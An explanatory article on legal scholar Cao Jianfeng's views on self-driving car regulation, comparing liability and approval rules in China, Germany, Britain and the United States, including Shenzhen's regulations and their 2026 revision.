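# Cao Jianfeng on self-driving car law in China and abroad

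## Who is Cao Jianfeng, and why do self-driving cars trouble the law?

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), also known as Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about the law and ethics of artificial intelligence. Some of his work is about self-driving cars, in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road. Chinese regulations use the broader term "intelligent connected vehicles" for cars with automated driving functions and network links. China issued its first three road-test licences for such cars in March 2018. By 2026, people in Shanghai and Shenzhen could hail a taxi with no one in the driver's seat.

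Traffic law sets rules for human drivers, but in a self-driving car the person may be reading, asleep or absent. Somebody has to decide whether such a car may use the road, how safe it must be, and who pays if it hits someone. Cao approached these questions from an unusual position, because he worked for about eleven years for a company that was developing driving software.

### Career and writings

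Cao earned his doctorate in law at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. From 2015 to 2026 he was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute, the in-house policy institute of the internet company behind WeChat. He is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School and was among the top 1% of cited legal scholars in China in 2024 and 2025, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Jianfeng Cao*.

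Self-driving cars are not Cao's main subject. The Berggruen profile lists his fields as AI safety and governance, technology ethics, intellectual property and internet law. The World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, a biography from his Tencent years, lists platform regulation, data protection and blockchain. Only a short, undated biography on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, mentions cars, including "regulation of self-driving technologies" among his fields. He seems to have come to the subject from AI law rather than traffic law, and his arguments support this.

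ChinaFile credits him with dozens of articles, so he may well have written more about self-driving cars than the two texts described here, which are certainly his.

The earlier one dates from July 2022, when Shenzhen had just adopted regulations on intelligent connected vehicles. China Policy, an English-language briefing on Chinese politics, printed four short points under his name about where the city should allow testing and commercial trials, and with what support. The points are a summary and don't include his reasoning.

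The other is a full article on who should be responsible for accidents caused by AI. Cao is its only named author, credited as a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute. It is available in an undated English machine translation on the website Coinlive. Cao discusses lawsuits brought after October 2024 and describes the European Union's AI Liability Directive as still in preparation. The European Commission gave up on that directive in February 2025, so he must have finished the article around the end of 2024. The translation is rough. For example, it uses "cyborgs" for the "electronic persons" to whom EU lawmakers proposed giving legal status, so no argument about Cao's views should depend on a single word of it.

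In the article, Cao considers whether AI needs its own liability system and concludes that adjusted versions of the existing rules on fault and defective products are enough. He discusses robotaxis alongside chatbots, humanoid robots and diagnostic software, so readers have to infer much of what he thinks about cars from what he thinks about AI in general.

### What Tencent had to gain

On 14 May 2018 the Shenzhen government gave Tencent the city's first licence to test a self-driving car on designated public roads, according to China Daily's *Tencent gets license to test self-driving car in Shenzhen* (2018). The car was a modified SUV with cameras and laser sensors on its roof and bodywork. Tencent described itself as a provider of driving software and services and promised an open platform for the industry. It had already signed up six carmakers, including BYD and Geely, to an alliance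 on internet-connected cars, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent gets go-ahead to test autonomous cars in Shenzhen*. S&P Global's *Tech innovators in the auto space* reports that Tencent's later automotive business centres on cloud services and digital infrastructure for car companies.

Tencent also sells TAD Sim, simulation software that tests driving systems in virtual traffic, which costs less than road testing and endangers nobody. The company's interest and Cao's published views are very close on this subject. The first of the four points in China Policy's 2022 briefing is support for using simulation in development and testing. The briefing also predicted that Shenzhen's new rules would help the simulation industry grow, and it described TAD Sim as a leader in that industry.

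Readers should know that Cao's employer, Tencent, stood to earn money from the policy. That proves nothing about his motives. There are good arguments for simulation, and many people with no shares in Tencent would make them.

The liability article is harder to read as company advocacy. Cao expects responsibility to move over time towards "providers", the people who develop and supply AI systems, which would include a seller of driving software. But he also argues against no-fault liability for high-risk AI (liability that does not depend on anyone's carelessness) and urges caution about compulsory AI insurance, and both positions would suit such a seller. A note at the end states that the article is for academic discussion only and does not represent his employer's views, which is a good reason not to quote it as Tencent's position. No disclaimer could establish whether a decade at the company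 influenced his thinking.

### The levels of automation

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, classifies automated driving on a scale from L0 to L5. At L0 the person does all the driving. At L1 the car helps with one task, such as keeping a steady speed. An L5 car would drive itself everywhere. The legal arguments are mostly about L2, L3 and L4.

An L2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. In 2026 a Changan Qiyuan A07 ran into the back of a stationary lorry on a Chinese motorway. Its data recorder showed that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 13 seconds and that the driver had not braked, according to a 1 June item on DoNews' *自动驾驶* page, a feed of self-driving news. Changan replied that the car had been going too fast to stop completely. Legally, the person in the driver's seat of an L2 car remains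 the driver even with their hands off the wheel.

At L3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a human must take over on request. In a motorway traffic jam, for example, the car might creep forward on its own while the driver answers an email. If roadworks shift the lanes and the system can no longer follow the markings, an alarm sounds, and the driver has a few seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. If the car hits a barrier during those seconds, the law has to decide whether the driver was driving.

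Some engineers want to keep this arrangement off the market. Li Deyi, a fellow of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a Shanghai conference in August 2019 that manufacturers should mass-produce only L4 vehicles and leave L3, with its transfer of control between car and human, to research, as TechNode (2019) reported. In 2018, by contrast, the head of Tencent's laboratory, Su Kuifeng, told China Daily that L3 was the laboratory's major focus.

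An L4 car needs no human within set conditions, for example inside a mapped part of a city. *作答｜探访打造智能车辆“最强大脑”的年轻人* (2026), a report by the Jiangsu news outlet 交汇点新闻, describes a reporter's ride in one from Century Avenue in Shanghai. The car drove five kilometres through the rush hour on a wet morning in autumn 2026, slowing, braking and dodging with nobody at the wheel. The passenger only had to fasten a seat belt. In the same report, Dai Dunfeng of the robotaxi company Pony.ai explains that drivers can take their feet off at L2, their hands and eyes off for a while at L3, and their brains off at L4.

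Dai also said that having a safety operator in the car or not is the difference between one and zero. He was talking about engineering, but this holds for the law too, because the police have someone to question as long as a person is behind the wheel.

### Where the law expects a driver

China's Road Traffic Safety Law, the national statute on road use, requires anyone who drives a motor vehicle to hold a driving licence, which certifies that a particular person has learned the rules, passed the tests and is fit to drive. This requirement makes sense at L2, and still does at L3, where the human is the backup driver. At L4, it is not obvious who should hold the licence. The passenger doesn't need to know how to drive, a technician who watches the car from a control room may never touch a steering wheel, and the software can drive but cannot take the test in any form the statute recognises.

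Regulators dealt with this at first by keeping a human in the car. Shenzhen required both a driver and a safety supervisor in Tencent's test vehicle. Four Chinese ministries opened a national pilot for L3 and L4 cars in November 2023. The lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues explain in their commentary on the notice, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王, 2023), that the ministries still required a safety operator in the driver's seat. This keeps the cars within the existing statute but gives up the main benefit of L4, driving without a human, which is reasonable for a trial but not for a taxi business.

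*On the Establishment of Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory System in China* (*论中国自动驾驶汽车监管制度的建立*) proposes another solution, which is to replace "driver" with "operator" in Chinese law to leave room for later technology. "Operator" would cover someone who starts a journey without steering. An examiner could not tell from the word alone what that person must be able to do, so the article recommends that the law define the term from the start.

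The same statute requires drivers to operate the car safely and forbids them to drive drunk or badly overtired. After a crash, they must stop, protect the scene, help the injured and call the police. These duties all assume that a person is in the driver's seat, and an empty robotaxi can stop after a crash but cannot bandage the injured.

On 5 July 2017 Li Yanhong (Robin Li), the chief executive of the search company Baidu, rode along Beijing's Fifth Ring Road in a self-driving car that his company had developed. The authorities penalised him for breaking traffic rules, according to Kawamoto and Yang (川本 and 楊, 2019) in *自動運転と刑法研究の新しい展開*, a Japanese article on Chinese criminal law. They take the episode as a sign that the conflict between the technology and the existing rules could no longer be ignored. They also recall that in January 2016 a young man named Gao Yaning died near Handan, in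 Hebei province, while driving his father's Tesla Model S with its driver assistance switched on.

Huang (黄) begins *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法应对*, an article on criminal liability, with the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An Uber test car had detected the woman as she crossed the road, but its software determined that no reaction was needed. The person in the driver's seat was not looking at the road, did not try to take over, and looked startled at the moment of impact. Huang argues that automation reduces the driver's role and changes the driver's state of mind, so a duty of care designed for constant control no longer fits. He would have the law recognise the automated system as the driver and allow the human to trust it to some degree, with a suitably reduced duty to pay attention.

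The Arizona case ended differently, with prosecutors bringing no charges against Uber and the person in the seat pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. That outcome is defensible because Uber had employed this person to watch the road. The same outcome would be much harder to defend if the person were the owner of an L3 car whose manufacturer had advertised that the driver could look away.

The remaining assumption concerns fault. When two motor vehicles collide in China, the law divides any loss not covered by compulsory insurance according to each side's fault. When a car hits a pedestrian, the vehicle's side pays by default, but its share falls to a tenth at most if it was not at fault. So in both kinds of crash, someone has to judge how the car was driven. Traffic officers are used to asking about a human driver's speed, attention and drinking, but at the roadside they have no means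 of answering the questions about sensors and code that arise when software is driving.

Criminal law is even harder to apply, because it punishes people for what they did or failed to do. Pi (皮), in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, argues that if a car causes a crash while driving itself, existing Chinese offences hardly apply to its producer, its user or anyone else. He thinks that, unless legislators provide otherwise, a person in the driver's seat who fails to take over does not commit the crime of causing a traffic accident. He proposes new safety duties for producers, with criminal penalties in serious cases. Huang and Pi agree that the person in the seat should carry a lighter burden, but Huang bases this on calling the system a driver, while Pi insists that the car is a product and can never be an offender.

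Lawyers outside China have tried to treat the self-driving car itself as the driver. In the American case Nilsson v. General Motors, which Cao discusses in his liability article, a motorcyclist knocked down by a self-driving car alleged that the car had driven negligently, as a person might, rather than that it was defective. Cao thinks courts should reject this reasoning.

For years the national statute did not address any of this. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, gave a first reading to a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would bring self-driving into national law for the first time, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*. According to *China Enhances Legal Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the People's Government of Hunan Province, the draft has a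 separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, with principles for handling traffic violations and arrangements for insurance. The draft also legally distinguishes self-driving from driver assistance. Cao published both of his texts before the draft existed, when Germany, Britain and several American states had already written their own rules.

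## What do German, British and American laws on self-driving cars offer as models?

Germany has amended its Road Traffic Act twice, first for cars with a backup driver and four years later for cars without one. Britain decided in 2018 who should pay for accidents and in 2024 what counts as safe. The US Congress has never passed a statute dedicated to the safety of self-driving cars, so the states decide much of the matter.

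It is hard to tell how much Cao drew on German, British or American law. His liability article discusses an American lawsuit, and he may have co-written an article on Britain's 2018 Act. No view on German law can safely be attributed to him.

### Germany

In June 2017 Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to allow L3 driving. A driver may hand control to the car and turn away from the traffic and the controls, as long as the system is working in the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. The person who switched the system on is still legally the driver.

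That driver must stay alert enough to take the wheel again without delay when the car signals them to, or when it should be obvious that the system can no longer drive safely. The duty to notice obvious problems is hard to reconcile with the permission to look away. Someone answering an email would hear a tyre burst but might not see fog building ahead, and the Act doesn't specify which of these counts as obvious.

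The government's more cautious draft left responsibility for accidents with the driver, who had to be able to override or switch off the system instantly, according to Traffic Technology Today's *Federal government approves draft law enabling autonomous driving in Germany*. Parliament kept the override and added express permission for drivers to turn their attention away from driving.

The draft also called for a "black box" to help decide liability. Under the final Act, the car records the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. If an L3 car hits a barrier at roadworks, this record should show whether the driver or the system was in control, but it won't show why the software failed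 to follow the lane markings.

The rules on compensation changed less, because German law already had one that applies even without a driver. The keeper (*Halter*), the person who runs a vehicle for their own account, is liable for harm from its operation without proof of fault. A victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The Act caps this no-fault liability, and the 2017 amendment doubled the caps for harm caused by automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The driver is also liable, but can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault.

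For several years, no L3 car was on sale to which these rules could apply. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the first L3 system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021, after Germany had amended the Act again.

The 2021 amendment allows L4 cars to carry people or goods with nobody at the wheel. In *迈入无人驾驶时代的德国道路交通法* (2022), Zhang Taolüe and Qian Rong of Tongji University explain it as an effort to keep the German car industry's leading position in the world. An L4 car needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which checks it against technical requirements. The authority responsible under the federal state's law must then approve the area where the car will run before the keeper can register it for driverless use.

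The technical requirements cover situations that a human driver would resolve by common sense. For example, if a lorry is blocking the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the data to a technical supervisor. The supervisor is a person outside the car who can approve the manoeuvre or switch the car off, but does not steer. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must put human life before property and must not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age.

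The 2021 amendment divides the duties that the 2017 amendment left with the driver among the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer. The keeper maintains the car and makes sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The supervisor responds to the car's requests and contacts the passengers if the car stops. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including hacking, and train the people involved.

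The keeper still pays without proof of fault, and the higher caps still apply. As Zhang Taolüe and Qian Rong point out, the keeper's compulsory insurance must now also cover the technical supervisor. A supervisor is not legally a driver, so a victim who sued one would have to prove negligence. German law exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from no-fault liability. That would have exempted many driverless shuttle buses, so the legislators lifted the exemption for such vehicles while they are driving themselves.

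Zhang Taolüe and Qian Rong find shortcomings in the German law but recommend that China learn from it. The law is attractive for a country whose traffic law expects a driver, because it gives police and victims identifiable people to turn to when the driver's seat is empty. But it also slows the rollout, since a company needs a new approval to expand into another district. In 2022 Cao suggested a looser approach for Shenzhen, including opening up all areas of the city, but he was discussing trials in that one city, so this doesn't show what he thought of the German law.

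### Britain

Compulsory motor insurance in Britain exists so that innocent victims receive fair compensation quickly. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that self-driving cars threaten this because some accidents will happen without any fault by the human "driver". An ordinary motor insurer pays because its customer is liable. If the customer did nothing wrong, the victim might have to sue the manufacturer and prove that the software was defective, which could take years.

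The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 removes that problem by making the insurer pay first. It extends compulsory insurance to automated vehicles, defined by a government list, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, including the person in the driving seat if they are hurt. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

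The insurer, however, owes nothing to a person if the accident happened only because that person let the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. It can also refuse to pay an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. These software rules go back to an earlier bill from 2017, described in Pinsent Masons' *New UK laws address driverless cars insurance and liability*. A pedestrian still receives compensation in such cases, and the insurer can then pursue the owner.

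The great merit of this system is that the dispute about sensors and code is between an insurer and a manufacturer, who can both afford experts. The technical questions are still just as hard. If insurers often lose, or decide that a claim costs more than it would recover, car owners will pay for defective software through their premiums. Insurance can also change what the law expects of drivers. Goudkamp writes in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that after car insurance became compulsory, courts across the common law world raised the standard of care for drivers, while officially still requiring only reasonable driving. Courts could similarly raise the standard for manufacturers when the other party is always an insurer.

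The Act came into force in April 2021, but the government's list was still empty when Parliament passed its next law on self-driving cars three years later.

Cao and Zhang Yanhong (张嫣红) appear to have written about the 2018 Act that same year in the journal 信息安全与通信保密, though the article's details are unconfirmed. If so, Cao knew the insurer-first model years before his liability article, in which he urges caution about compulsory insurance for AI. That caution need not conflict with the British model, because Britain extended a kind of insurance that every motorist already had to buy, whereas compulsory cover for AI in general would need a new market.

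The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows a car to drive itself only if it can travel "autonomously", "safely" and "legally". A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. It travels legally if the risk of it breaking traffic rules is acceptably low. The government judges these requirements for particular places and circumstances, so a car might qualify for motorways but not for city streets.

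"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. That definition would be nearly meaningless without further guidance, so the Act requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers write and both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The driver standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate accident statistics for careful and competent drivers.

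Every approved car must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, but are not required to.

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself. Under Part 2, this person commits no offence because of how the car drives. When the car needs help, it issues a "transition demand" and must keep driving safely long enough for the person to prepare and take over. If nobody responds, the car must still deal with the situation safely.

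At the roadworks, a British user-in-charge would not be guilty of a driving offence if the car hit the barrier while they were still looking up from an email. Once the transition period ends, they are responsible for the driving again, unless the car failed to deal safely with their failure to respond. They must be sober and qualified throughout, and they lose this protection if they deliberately tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. Germany's 2017 rule is stricter, because it requires the driver to notice obvious trouble even when the car has given no warning.

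The Act provides for licensed operators of cars that need no one in the driving seat. These operators must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Running such a car without a licensed operator would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if it killed someone. The company responsible for the car and the operator responsible for the journey resemble Cao's "providers" and his "users", who own, deploy or operate an AI system. He may not have borrowed the idea, since it is a natural way to divide responsibility.

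Most of this was not yet in force in June 2026, when the official text still marked all of Part 1, which contains the safety test and the authorisation scheme, as prospective. Ministers published draft safety principles that month and took comments until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). They cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a final version. There can be no user-in-charge without an authorised car, so nobody yet has the protection from prosecution. The government aims to have self-driving vehicles safely in use by 2027, as Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* reports.

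Nearly all of Part 5, which covers permits for driverless taxis and buses, took effect sooner, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Applicants also need the consent of local licensing bodies, which may consider more than the risk of crashes. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion, disabled access and emergency services among its criteria for consent. From 7 January 2027, sellers will have to stop using words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to advertise cars that only assist a driver.

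London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the service runs on Uber with cars from the British company Wayve, and that the law requires a human in the car because the cars hold ordinary private hire licences. The 2024 Act is therefore still largely untested as a model.

### The United States

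American law traditionally regulates the car and the driver separately. The federal government sets standards for building vehicles, and the states license drivers, register cars, write traffic rules and decide most questions of liability. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer's software is both part of the vehicle and the driver, so it falls under both federal and state authority.

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and order recalls afterwards. A car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals needs no federal permission to drive itself. A car without them may break standards that assume a human driver, in which case the manufacturer must ask for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. For this reason, Robohub's *Congress’ automated driving bills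 are both more and less than they seem* (2017) argued that existing law mattered at least as much as the bills Congress was debating.

The House of Representatives passed one of those bills, H.R. 3388, in September 2017. It would have raised the exemption limit in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year and stopped the states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving systems. The states would have kept control of registration, insurance and liability. The Senate never voted on its own version, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

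A similar dispute returned in 2026 over the new SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards, override state laws on self-driving cars and allow manufacturers to leave out the steering wheel, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill would cover L3, L4 and L5 and write those levels into federal law for the first time, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

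A separate bill for self-driving lorries and buses, the BUILD America 250 Act, advanced through a House committee in May and includes the first federal framework for commercial self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). After the November elections, Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged Congress to abandon the bill, while the Democrat likely to lead the committee wanted to use it as the starting point for a new one. Any bill not enacted by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

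Federal regulators can change their own standards without a new statute. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The administration was also working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Those requirements would be the bigger change, because states have been the ones regulating behaviour on the road.

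California shows what a state can do in the meantime. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit. Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that rules approved on 28 April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each test phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to charge passengers needs further permits from another state agency.

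The safety case probably matters more than the mileage. In the United States, about one person dies in a road accident for every 80 million miles driven, so 50,000 miles without a death is almost no evidence of how often a car would kill someone. Those miles can still reveal common faults, such as stopping in front of fire engines.

California has also partly addressed the problem of the missing driver. Its vehicle code defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the system to engage. This is more precise than just replacing "driver" with "operator", as some have proposed for China, but it didn't help the police much. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which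 has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer must also report collisions, system failures and cars that get stuck.

California requires manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance or similar security, but it doesn't have Britain's rule that the insurer pays the victim first. Victims claim under ordinary state liability law, as in Nilsson v. General Motors. Cao's one clear comment on the American system is his objection to the argument in that case that the car itself was negligent. General Motors settled in 2018, so no court ruled on the argument.

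His objection concerns compensation and doesn't rule out using a human driver as the standard when a regulator decides whether to approve a car. Britain's 2024 Act does this without treating the car as a person.

The table sets out the main rules, with California standing for the American states.

| Law | Who grants permission | Safety test | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 (L3) | The vehicle approval authority; the driver needs no special permit | Technical approval, with a driver ready to take over | The keeper or the keeper's insurer, without proof of fault |
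| Germany, 2021 (L4) | The federal authority for the car, the authority under state law for the area | Technical requirements, including the ability to stop safely | The keeper or the keeper's insurer, whose cover includes the technical supervisor |
| Britain, 2018 and 2024 | The Secretary of State, once Part 1 of the 2024 Act is in force | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The car's insurer, which then has recourse |
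| United States (California) | The state; no federal approval in advance | Federal vehicle standards, plus California's test miles and safety case | Whoever is liable under state law, or their insurer |

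## How does China decide which self-driving cars may use the road?

A self-driving car in China needs permission from different offices at several stages. Cities decide who may test cars and who may carry passengers on a trial basis. A ministry in Beijing normally decides which models may go on sale, the police register each car, and city transport departments license taxi businesses.

| Stage | What it allows | Who decides |
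|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Trying out self-driving functions on designated public roads | The city's industry, transport and police authorities |
| Demonstration application | Carrying people or goods on a trial basis | The same city authorities |
| Market access | Selling the model and registering it | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or, for sales in Shenzhen only, the city's industry bureau |
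| Registration | Using the car on the road outside a trial | The traffic police |
| Commercial service | Running a transport business with the car | The city's transport authorities |

### From test plates to market access

Cities wrote the first rules for testing self-driving cars. Beijing's 2017 rules were the first in the country, according to Yu, Zhu and Zheng in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*. In April 2018, three ministries issued national rules that left provinces and cities to choose the roads and approve the applicants. In 2021, the ministries replaced these with rules that also covered demonstration application.

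Cities still set the detailed rules. A 2026 draft from the Xiamen Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则*, divides the work among city agencies. The industry bureau coordinates and checks each model's national approval, the police issue temporary plates and deal with accidents, and the transport bureau manages "demonstration operation", an extra stage for trial services run as a business.

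A company needs a record of self-driving on the road to move up a stage. Jining, in Shandong province, generally requires 240 hours or 1,000 km before demonstration application, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. Companies will presumably choose the distance, since a car averaging 30 km/h in city traffic covers 1,000 km in about 33 hours. Jiangmen, in Guangdong, has the same threshold for trial rides, but a company that wants to charge fares with nobody in the driver's seat must first have completed 200,000 km of testing and 100,000 km of demonstration, and have carried 10,000 passengers.

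This experience does not entitle a company to sell the car. The four-ministry pilot of November 2023 was meant to connect the trials to market access for L3 and L4 cars. Under the procedure Duan and colleagues describe, a carmaker applies together with a "user", such as a robotaxi company, that will run the cars. The city where the cars will drive must agree, the province reviews the plan and recommends it, and the four ministries choose the entrants with the help of experts. The carmaker then tests the car in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads, following a plan that the industry and public security ministries have confirmed.

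The carmaker must pass before it can apply to the industry ministry for market access. The ministry publishes any approval with an expiry date and a permitted area, and the companies must use technology such as an electronic fence to stop the car from driving itself elsewhere. The user must insure each car for at least 5 million yuan against accidents, on top of the compulsory insurance. The carmaker needs the ministry's approval for software updates.

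Yu and colleagues report that the ministries had selected nine companies by June 2024. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that two models, both L3, received conditional approval in 2025. That is slow for a country whose cities compete to host robotaxis. It affects the robotaxis too, because Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require a car in commercial service to be in the ministry's national catalogue, even if it never leaves Shanghai.

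### Shenzhen's own catalogue

Shenzhen's regulations of June 2022 created another route to approval. A manufacturer may sell a self-driving car there if the model is in either the national catalogue or the city's own, according to the official English text, Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024). To get a model into the city's catalogue, the manufacturer sends documents to the industry bureau for review and then has the car tested by a laboratory that the bureau recognises. The bureau lists models that meet Shenzhen's own standards, and it can restrict where and for what purpose people use them.

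The owner then registers the car with the traffic police. This requires a data link to the government's monitoring platform, compulsory insurance, additional third-party insurance and, if the car carries people, passenger insurance. A taxi company also needs a business permit and a transport certificate for each car. The regulations apply only inside the special economic zone, so a listing in the Shenzhen catalogue does not help a manufacturer sell cars in Guangzhou.

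Shenzhen's regulations divided cars into conditionally, highly and fully automated. China Policy equated these with L3, L4 and L5, but "highly automated" didn't match L4. An L4 car on the SAE scale needs no human within its set conditions, whereas Shenzhen required a highly automated car to have a driver who sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over at any time.

The regulations allowed only a "fully" automated car to operate without a driver, and defined it as a car that can do whatever a human driver can on all kinds of roads. No company had such a car. Even a car that met this definition could have driven only in areas and on roads that the traffic police had designated, even though it would have been able to handle all kinds of roads. The driverless robotaxis that companies were developing were L4 cars, which still needed testing and demonstration permits to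 use the road.

Shenzhen's L3 rule is also stricter than Germany's, which lets drivers turn away from the traffic while an L3 system is working. Drivers in Shenzhen must keep monitoring their surroundings, so answering an email would break the rules even if the car were driving well. Under this rule, an L3 car seems to offer its owner little that a good L2 car doesn't.

In China Policy's briefing, Gu Dasong, a transport scholar at Southeast University, also objected that the regulations required L3 and L4 cars to have a manual driving mode and the equipment for it without specifying what this meant. Traditionally it means a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake pedal, but removing the steering wheel is one of the industry's ultimate goals. With such loose wording, a manufacturer could argue that a joystick is enough, while an official could refuse the car because it has no pedals. Gu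 still welcomed the regulations as a step forward, but he thought it remained to be seen how the city's technical standards would handle this.

### Why Shenzhen could legislate first

China's Legislation Law lets local legislatures make rules on a subject before any national law exists, except on matters reserved for the central authorities. Yu and colleagues argue that this power covers self-driving cars because regulating them is basically road traffic management, which local governments have long handled. Several provinces regulated electric bicycles this way before a comprehensive national law existed.

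Ordinary local regulations must conform to national statutes, and the Road Traffic Safety Law is written for cars with a licensed driver. Shenzhen has a further power because it is a special economic zone, one of the areas China set up to try out economic reforms. Under Article 84 of the Legislation Law and an authorisation from the National People's Congress, its legislature can adapt national laws within the zone as long as it respects their basic principles. This allowed Shenzhen to write rules for driverless cars without waiting for the national statute to change.

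Places without Shenzhen's special lawmaking power achieved less. Jiangsu province added self-driving clauses to its traffic regulations in 2023 but left testing, market access and registration to the existing rules, and Yu and colleagues see no breakthrough for commercial use there. They think the laws of Suzhou, Wuxi and Hangzhou mostly offer general encouragement. Shanghai's legislature has a power similar to Shenzhen's to make regulations for the city's Pudong New Area, and used it in November 2022 to pass a law on driverless cars there.

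### Cao's four points and the 2026 revision

China Policy's 2022 briefing on the Shenzhen regulations lists four points under Cao's name:

- support for simulation in developing and testing the technology
- opening all areas to road testing, demonstration and commercial pilots
- giving the districts authority to manage these activities
- an emphasis on commercial operation

All four correspond closely to the regulations. Article 18 encourages companies to build simulation platforms. Article 17 lets the city choose districts with good roadside infrastructure, open them fully to testing and demonstration, and explore commercial pilots there. Each district writes the detailed rules, and the city approves them. Cao may therefore have been pointing to what he liked in the new regulations rather than asking for more. "Opening all areas" may also mean opening the whole of selected districts, as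 the regulations provide, rather than the whole city at once.

Later law is partly in line with Cao's view of simulation. In January 2026, China issued its first national standard for simulation testing of automated driving. It includes requirements for the credibility of the software, because a simulator that models wet roads incorrectly can pass cars that skid on them. Regulators accept simulation alongside track and road tests, but not as a replacement for them. Companies that sell simulators, including Tencent, benefit whether simulation supplements those tests or replaces them.

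Shenzhen revised its regulations on 25 May 2026, with effect from 1 July. The new text, in the city government's official gazette, replaces the city's own definitions of the three types of car with a reference to the national standard. The driver of an L3 car must still watch the road. An L4 car may now have no driver, but it must still have a manual driving mode and the equipment for it, unless it is of a special type or for a special use. The revision doesn't define that equipment either, so Gu's criticism still applies four years later.

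Shenzhen may now open several districts to testing and demonstration, or explore opening the whole city "in an orderly way". Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports the change. Its headline is accurate about the legal power but could mislead passengers, because cars without a driver may still go only where the traffic police have designated. Some people on social media took the revision to mean that large numbers of robotaxis would soon arrive and put ride-hailing drivers out of work. According to Coinlive, a representative of a local industry association replied that the city had not yet issued any policy for commercial pilots, and that the timing would depend on infrastructure and safety assessments.

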